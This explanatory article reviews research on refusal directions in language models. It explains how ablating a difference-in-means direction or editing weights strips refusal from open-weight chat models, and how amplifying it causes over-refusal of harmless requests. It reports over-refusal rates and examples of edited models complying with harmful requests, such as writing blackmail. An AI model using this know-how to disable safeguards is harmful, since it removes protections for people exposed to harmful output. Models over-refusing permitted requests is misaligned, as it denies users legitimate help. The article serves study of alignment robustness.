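# Why removing refusal from language models is easier than steering them toward safety

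## What are refusal directions and activation steering?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that controls whether the model declines a request. Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing those activations while the model runs, without retraining it. Erasing the refusal direction tends to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it tends to make the model refuse more. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and edit them.

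### How chat models learn to refuse

A chat model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text and does not consistently refuse requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B on 420 harmful prompts, and the model gave harmful answers to 72.1% of them.

Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers: a refusal where the request is harmful, a helpful reply where it is not. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

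total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests, with refusals as the target) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests, with helpful answers as the target)

The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target answer, and α sets how much weight refusal gets. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

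Safety training also teaches the model to refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful examples, so this over-refusal is present before any steering. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate those with refusal too. Xue and colleagues tested this by removing the harmful part of training requests, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 variant with its safety training undone refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, and 71% after fine-tuning with harmless examples mixed in (α = 0.2).

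The rate of over-refusal depends on the training method. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, over-refusal on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 0.4% in the base model to 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It was only 0.8% when the training examples included written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. But the same approach left Llama-3.1-8B at 42.8%, so it doesn't prevent over-refusal in every model.

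*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness in OpenAI's earlier training, which taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or decline. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring the answer instead of the request. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a careful partial answer can still receive a substantial reward, while a clearly unsafe one receives none.

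### Directions in the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

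A direction in this space is a particular mixture of those numbers, and an activation's distance along it serves as a score. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store each concept as a direction, and the score measures how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from older models that assigned a vector to each word. In those models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", as if a single shift led from male to female.

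*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, but not all. Experimenters have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and refusal, but they have also found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral. Results also depend on which concept researchers test for. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of black against white pieces was right only 62–75% of the time, while a readout of "my" against "your" pieces was right 99% of the time. The mathematical arguments for the hypothesis cover only a model's last layer, and refusal experiments mostly intervene earlier. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether refusal is a direction in a given model.

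The usual way to look for one is the difference in means:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ(harmful) is the average activation, at one layer and one token position, over a set of harmful requests, and μ(harmless) is the same average over harmless ones. The subtraction roughly cancels features the two sets share, such as grammar and chat formatting. The resulting vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

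The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets, which may not be refusal itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed candidate vectors at many layers and positions and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively while disturbing little else. They acknowledge that this vector, called the "refusal direction" because of its effect on behaviour, might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

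### Adding and erasing

Write x for an activation and r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length one. The two interventions are:

- **Addition:** x becomes x + a·r, where the number a sets the strength.
- **Directional ablation:** x becomes x − (x·r̂) r̂, which subtracts the projection of x on r̂ and so sets the component along that direction to zero.

Suppose a toy stream has two dimensions, and the first is the refusal direction. A harmful request produces (6, 4) and a harmless one produces (1, 3). Ablation sets the refusal component to zero, whatever its value, and leaves the other number unchanged, giving (0, 4) and (0, 3). Adding 5 units along the refusal direction instead gives (11, 4) and (6, 3), so the harmless request now has the refusal component that the harmful one had originally.

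The added vector is called a steering vector, and uniform steering adds it with the same strength on every prompt. A negative a pushes the model away from refusal. This differs from ablation, which sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, because subtracting a fixed amount can fall short of zero or overshoot it. Strengths are also hard to compare across models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) used a unit-length direction in every model, but a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B.

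Difference in means requires the researcher to choose the concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, each multiplied by how active it is. These directions are called features, and many are interpretable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

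The reconstruction is approximate. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and replacing the original activations with it loses the rest unless the experimenter adds the error back. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, stresses that a feature that works for steering may not be one the model itself relies on. Features also don't always steer better than simpler methods. In a benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, the plain difference in means scored 84.5 and a version built from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers.

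### How researchers score the result

Studies in this literature often use four measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully under a given attack. Capability benchmarks are used to check whether the intervention has reduced the model's general abilities. Common ones are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

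An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues steered one Llama model hard toward refusal through its attention heads, it produced the word "I" over and over. Attacks can also produce useless answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safety training, tend to make a model less capable, so older automatic measures counted answers of little use as successful attacks.

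The least compute-intensive way to detect refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a keyword judge that counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 such phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not a block or error message from the provider. This takes almost no compute, even for some 215,000 responses, but it misclassifies answers that apologise and then comply, as well as refusals in unusual words. GPT-5's partial answers would also be hard to classify this way.

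The alternative is to have another model judge whether the answer is harmful. This measures harm rather than refusal, so the two scores can differ greatly. The fine-tuned Gemma model had 36.0% over-refusal by phrase matching, but a harm classifier flagged 0.0% of its answers because a refusal to answer a harmless question is safe text. Arditi and colleagues reported both kinds of score for this reason.

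Measurements of harm also depend on the judge. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) changed only the judging model in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, the reported attack success rate moved by up to 82 percentage points. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that evaluators that break the judgement into structured steps agree better with people than those that ask for a single overall verdict. Comparing attack success rates across papers therefore gives weak evidence. It is much safer to compare rates before and after an intervention within one study, using the same judge.

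Joad and colleagues chose the prompts for their test set so that the unsteered model handled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. The model's refusal and over-refusal rates before steering are therefore both 50%, and don't measure how often it over-refuses in ordinary use.

### Who can intervene

People who use a chat model through a website or a paid interface can only send and receive text, so they cannot change the model's activations. The company that hosts the model can change them, and can therefore steer every conversation. Anthropic did this publicly with *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which it served for 24 hours as a research demonstration.

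A person who downloads the weights of an open-weight model has the same control over their copy as a host has. They can erase a direction as the model runs, or edit the weights so that the model never writes to that direction; people call a published model with this edit an abliterated model. They can also leave out any protection in the surrounding software, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a host puts before the conversation), a filter or a steering vector. A host can therefore use steering as a defence against its users, but steering doesn't defend against someone who has the weights unless that person chooses to keep it on.

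### Two claims

The contrast between removing refusal and steering toward safety consists of two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The removal claim is that erasing one direction in many open-weight chat models stops them from refusing harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that Arditi and colleagues ran on 13 models in 2024. The claim would be wrong if refusal survived the erasure in other models or for other kinds of request, or if the models that stopped refusing also became much less capable.

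The claim about steering is that pushing activations toward refusal makes a model safer but also makes it refuse harmless requests, lose ability or behave erratically. Joad and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal rose together as they increased the steering strength, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same pattern, along with lower benchmark scores. These experiments apply the same steering to every prompt. A method that steered only on harmful requests would count against the general claim.

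## Does removing one direction really switch off refusal?

Removing one direction mostly switched off refusal in the chat models of 2024, with little loss of ability. In newer models, the same kind of edit sometimes leaves most refusals in place, and in reasoning models it does more damage. People can still strip most refusals from some of the newest open-weight models, but removing one direction may not be enough.

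### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful requests from published test sets and 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's request and the model's answer, which gave them many candidate vectors per model.

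To choose among the candidates they used a second set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They took the vector whose erasure lowered refusal most, provided that it passed three checks:

- Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Erasing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.
- It could not come from the last layers, where an erasure might only stop the model from producing particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

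A vector chosen this way is bound to do well on the requests used to choose it, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, but erasing the direction at every layer and token eliminated most of the refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

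A second measure gives a slightly weaker result. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated 97% of Llama 3 8B's answers safe before the erasure and 15% afterwards. At least 14% of the answers after the erasure were therefore not refusals but were still rated safe. In some of these, the model engaged with the request but said nothing dangerous. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that there isn't any.

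Erasing the direction removes the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests without blocking the phrases it used to refuse them. When the experimenters asked the edited Llama 3 8B to repeat the sentence that the original had used to refuse, it did so.

Researchers already knew in 2023 that they could remove refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. In the same comparison, fine-tuning brought Llama 3 8B's refusals down to 0%. But it requires harmful answers for the model to imitate, while finding the direction requires only the requests. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the direction method at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

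When the experimenters added the same vector to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the result can depend heavily on the system prompt. The figures below are attack success rates on 159 harmful requests.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction erased, with system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
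|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its default system prompt in place, the edited Llama-2 70B still gave harmful answers only 4.4% of the time. That prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But Llama 2's prompt did little to protect the edited Qwen models, lowering Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Qwen 7B stayed near its average of 77%, while the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30% and varied widely.

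Llama 2 seems to respond more to instructions in general, including instructions to be safe. Erasing the direction removed its default refusals, but a suitable prompt restored many of them. Such a prompt doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, because they can leave it out.

### How edited models spread

Anyone with the weights can also make the erasure permanent by editing them. Arditi and colleagues prove that this edit is equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs. The edited model is an ordinary file that its maker can share and others can run without knowing anything about activations.

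As of late 2026, a public catalogue listed more than 15,000 abliterated models (models edited to remove refusal) from more than 3,600 authors. The number of distinct edits must be smaller, because the catalogue includes repackaged copies, and some of the models were also fine-tuned. Still, a user who wants a chat model that doesn't refuse usually doesn't need to do the editing themselves.

### Do newer models resist?

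Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for untested models. By 2026, the developer of a newer removal method had reported that erasing directions works easily on older models but often fails on the latest ones.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. An automated search tried 100 versions of each edit on each model. Of the versions that barely changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts, the search kept the one that left the fewest refusals. Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, and WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, labelled the answers.

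The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused. The last column averages several direction-based methods. One erases the plain difference in means, and the others refine the direction first or erase more than one direction.

| Older → newer model | Unedited | Difference in means erased | Average change, all direction-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 47.4% → 74.3% | +10.7 points |
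| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 73.8% → 90.1% | +4.7 points |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 33.5% → 68.3% | +36.9 points |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 32.8% → 28.5% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 20.6% → 54.6% | +17.3 points |

After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor. The OLMo pair is the clearest case of a newer model resisting removal. The two models refused almost equally often before editing, but after one refined single-direction method, the older model refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one 65.0%.

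The other increases are harder to interpret. Three of the newer models refused more than their predecessors before any edit, and in both Qwen pairs this accounts for roughly all of the average increase. Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. There was a 49.3-point increase on those requests and a 6.8-point decrease on the public test sets. The results also depend on chance in the search. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the share of refusals typically changed by 9 points, and in one case by 25. Only the OLMo increase was larger than this variation could plausibly explain under both statistical models Young tried.

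So the developer's claim holds for some models but not as a general rule. Young cites earlier work by Hadetskyi and colleagues, who studied 24 open models and also found that susceptibility depended on the particular model rather than on its size.

For the removal claim, the absolute refusal rates matter more than the trend. Erasing the plain difference in means left all ten models, old and new, refusing at least 20% of the prompts, and it had no effect on Gemma-4-31B. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 1% in Llama 3 8B.

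Differences between the two experiments could account for part of this. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction completely and everywhere in the model, while Young's search edited fewer parts and could choose a weaker edit. The prompts and the judge were also different. Still, I would not expect someone who had read only the 2024 results to predict 90%.

Part of the resistance comes from the models' design, not their safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each component before adding it to the residual stream, which restores some of the erased direction. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, refusals fell further in all four models, by 3 to 20 points. The gap between the two OLMo models stayed almost as large, so something else must make the newer one more resistant. Young did not measure whether the newer model stores refusal in more than one direction.

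These edits also left more refusals than necessary, because the search allowed only small changes to the model. Among edits published by other people, one version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the best edit in Young's search, and one version of Olmo-3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both versions' average benchmark scores stayed within a point of the originals. Refusal can therefore still be removed from these two newer models with only a modest loss of performance, although these results don't establish that a single direction was enough.

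Young also tried the newer method whose developer had made the original claim. It adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones, without looking for a direction. Gemma-4-31B, on which erasing the difference in means had failed, refused only 0.6% of the prompts after this edit. Qwen3.8-27B still refused 40.4%, compared with 6.1% for the older Qwen model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the Gemma result shows that a model can completely resist one kind of edit and have almost no resistance to another.

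Refusals are also harder to count after an edit. In the unedited models, phrase matching and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the edited models the score fell to about 0.4, partly because long answers that comply often contain a disclaimer. No person checked the labels, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

### Reasoning models

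Young switched reasoning off in every test. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can refuse at more than one point. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four such models. Two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model, and the others are Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Only GPT-OSS-20B has documented training in reasoning about safety rules.

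They first tested whether the reasoning affects the decision to refuse. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. If the decision were already fixed before the reasoning began, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. But fixing the chain roughly halved the spread of scores in the two DeepSeek models. In GPT-OSS-20B it cut the spread from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was written.

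Sometimes a single sentence in a model's reasoning determined whether it complied. On a request about identity theft, the Llama-based DeepSeek model nearly always complied when its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might do it (average score 0.98), and always refused when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to do it (0.00). In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision tended to form more gradually.

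This makes it less obvious where to look for a refusal direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one from the tokens at the end of the prompt, as in the 2024 work, and another from the tokens of the chain of thought. The two had little in common in most cases. They then erased each in turn and measured the effect in two ways:

| Model | Prompts refused, unedited | Refused, reasoning direction erased | Refused, prompt direction erased | Average score on 24 firmly refused prompts (reasoning / prompt direction erased) |
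|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 / 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 / 0.56 |

The middle columns make removal look almost as effective as it was in 2024, and the last column makes it look about half effective. The two measures cover different prompts. The refusal percentages come from 487 held-out prompts, including borderline ones that some of the models already answered. The scores come from 24 prompts that all four models refused consistently. The percentages also count a prompt as refused only if its average over repeated attempts is below 0.4. A model that refuses a request in half of its attempts and complies fully in the other half would not count as refusing it.

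Much of GPT-OSS-20B's shortfall comes from broken outputs rather than refusals. With the prompt direction erased, 39.9% of its attempts never finished because the reasoning looped or turned into gibberish, and unfinished attempts score 0. Almost all the finished attempts were harmful. Qwen3-8B finished nearly every attempt under the same edit but still averaged only 0.60, so in that model the erasure was incomplete.

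The sample is small, with only four models, none larger than 20 billion parameters, and a single judge scored all the answers. But the results support a weaker version of the removal claim for reasoning models, which is that erasing a direction sharply reduces refusal but doesn't reliably turn it off.

### What removal costs

The claim that removing refusal reduces a model's ability only slightly also began with the 2024 experiments. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited and unedited versions of all 13 models on six benchmarks. On five of them, which cover knowledge, common sense and mathematics, the average drop was below 1%, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lost two points on MMLU.

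Scores on the sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions invite false answers, and many are about conspiracies and stereotypes. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B replied that there is no evidence that they are. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and suggested motives for a cover-up. Correcting a false premise is a little like refusing, because the model declines to go along with the user's question, so an edit aimed at refusal could plausibly weaken it too.

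In later tests, the harm to a model's other abilities depended heavily on how the edit was made and on which model received it. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four publicly available tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest loss on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, was 18.8 points, about a quarter of that model's original score and far outside the margin of error. The largest gain was 1.5 points, close to that margin. Two of the simpler tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models. Mathematics declined more than the other abilities tested, perhaps because one wrong step spoils the answer.

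In the 2026 experiments on release pairs, the 42 main edited models' average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The correction for Gemma's and OLMo's rescaling lowered scores much more in two cases. Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average, with a 53-point drop on one programming test, and OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average. Both edits had passed the search's check that the model's first words on harmless prompts barely changed, so that check is poor evidence that a model's abilities are intact.

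Erasing the direction hurt reasoning models more. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested theirs on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores typically fell by 5–30% of their original value, with two exceptions. These tests are harder than the ones from 2024, which may explain some of the difference. A small disturbance can also do more damage over a long chain of thought.

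Removal can also benefit ordinary users. In 41 of those 42 edited models, refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly. The exception was the Gemma edit that had failed to remove refusal.

Benchmarks measure whether answers are right, but an edit can change a model in other ways. One experiment looked for such changes in 21,600 stock-market predictions. Each week for 18 weeks, edited and unedited versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. There is no reason to refuse such a question, and the models never did, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

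The edited models were more optimistic than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They justified their predictions at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty when told to criticise them. The edit also made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares, so the optimism didn't reflect better judgement. It is hard to generalise from two models, but anyone who uses an abliterated model to make decisions should expect the edit to have changed more than its refusals.

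### How much harm follows

A model that no longer refuses a harmful task may still be unable to help with it. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an edited Gemma 7B responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. Phrase matching counts this as a successful removal of refusal, but Llama Guard 2 rated the answer safe.

In Young's main experiments, a classifier judged that about 75% of the answers that weren't refusals contained harmful material. This figure doesn't measure whether the material would work.

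Earlier work that Young reviews suggests that the gap between a model's willingness to comply with unsafe requests and its ability to carry them out can be large. In an experiment by David and Gervais, erasing one vector raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that abliterated programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their success rate depended on model size.

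How much this limits the harm depends on the request. Llama 3 70B wrote a fluent blackmail message once its refusal direction was removed, because it could already write persuasively and refusal was the only obstacle. When a task requires expertise the model lacks, removing refusal produces a confident but possibly useless answer. The same edit therefore becomes more dangerous as open-weight models become more capable.

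## What happens when refusal is turned up instead of removed?

Adding a refusal direction makes a chat model refuse more harmful requests, but at high strength the model refuses almost everything else too. In some models, it also worsens answers to questions unrelated to safety. Weaker steering can be more selective, though how much it helps varies between models and is hard to measure.

### Eleven directions, one trade-off

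A model may decline a request because it is harmful or too vague, because the model can't do the task (transcribing a recording, for example), or because the user is treating the model as a person. Joad and colleagues tested whether these kinds of refusal have separate directions, and whether some directions are better for steering than others.

They sorted prompts from four public datasets into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and four cover vague or impossible requests. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal and includes harmless prompts with alarming words. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

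Many of the resulting directions were quite different from each other. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical pairs scored 0.4–0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes scored 0.92, while those for general harmful requests and incomplete requests scored 0.13. Two directions computed from different prompts in the same category usually scored at least 0.95, so random variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences.

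At high strength, nearly all the directions had the same effect. The table shows five of them. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts that the steered model refused, followed by the share of harmless ones.

| Category used to compute the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
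| Over-refusal test set | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

The test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. By design, the unsteered model makes 100 errors on it: 50 harmful requests answered and 50 harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything also makes 100 errors, all of them on harmless prompts. Overall accuracy depends only on the gap between the two refusal rates:

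accuracy = 50% + (refusal rate − over-refusal rate) / 2

Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Steering changed which errors the models made but didn't reduce the number of errors.

### Weaker steering

Lower strengths gave better results. These are the ranges across all 11 directions in Gemma:

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
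|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 83–87% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 58–79% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 50–74% |

At a strength of 10, Gemma seems to have improved on both counts, with refusals of harmless prompts falling from 50% to below 30%. It is strange that steering toward refusal would reduce refusals, but the true starting point may not have been 50%. When Joad and colleagues remeasured the unsteered Llama model, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, although the test set should have put both at 50%. If the same happened with Gemma, some of the apparent improvement was there before any steering.

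The Llama results at least have a measured baseline. At a strength of 1.0, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 2 to 16 points, depending on the direction, and refusals of harmless ones by 4 to 8. With the direction for help with crimes, for example, the model refused 60% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones. At 2.5, it refused 100% of both. (The accuracy figures published with the low-strength Llama rates don't follow from them, so the rates may contain errors too.)

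Weak steering can therefore be somewhat selective, but steering Llama strongly enough to stop most of its remaining harmful answers also made it refuse nearly every harmless prompt.

### Why different directions act alike

The same directions were much less effective at removing refusal. Joad and colleagues erased each one and counted how many normally refused prompts the model then answered.

| Direction erased | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
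|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mix of all 11 categories (average of five samples) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Best direction found for each model | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, adding the hate-speech direction made the model refuse everything, while erasing it removed 0.4% of refusals. So for a direction computed from a single category, increasing refusal was easier than removing it.

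Geometry could explain this. If a category's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction that controls refusal, adding 100 units of it moves the activation 50 units toward refusal, which may be enough. But if an activation lies entirely along the controlling direction, erasing the category's direction removes only 0.5², or a quarter, of its refusal component, and the rest may still be enough for the model to refuse. Adding more of an imprecise direction can compensate for the imprecision, but erasure has no strength to increase.

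The 70–87% in the last row of the table comes from the best of several ways of choosing prompts, according to Joad and colleagues' detailed results. Their main results attribute the same figures to a direction mixed from all 11 categories, and they take this as evidence that the categories share a common core. But directions that sampled the categories evenly removed only 35–46% on average, and in Qwen the result ranged from 17% to 64% depending on the sample. Qwen's best direction came from a curated set of prompts from one dataset, so its effectiveness can't have come from mixing categories.

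The sparse autoencoder features provide better evidence for a common core. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at one layer by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The top 1,000 features for any two categories had between 767 and 977 in common, whereas random lists of that length would share about 61. Most categories were compared against the same harmless prompts, which probably raised the overlap. Still, steering with the average of only ten top features from a category produced the same rise in both kinds of refusal.

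Features outside the core seem to affect how the model phrases its refusal. When Gemma was steered with the direction from incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it didn't understand the question. With the direction from impossible tasks, it replied that it has no body. Across 25 harmful prompts, every refusal under the impossible-task direction cited the model's limitations, while every refusal under the general safety direction cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

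Two other papers fit this account. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Adding the direction for either kind generally raised refusal, most strongly in Llama models, and shifted the stated reason toward that kind. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that erasing one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals, but directions found from safety refusals did little to suppress other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues saw the same split in Gemma. After they erased a safety direction, refusals of requests for hate speech or help with crimes fell to zero, but the model still declined 34–45% of the vague or impossible requests it had previously declined.

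### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues had already found this trade-off in 2024, when they tried to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model safer (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*). They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and took as candidates the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then amplified each feature on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusal of unsafe prompts.

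They then fixed that feature at a high value on every prompt. This works much like uniform steering, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. They tested two values, 10 and 12, and compared them with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and refuse harmful requests.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
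| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
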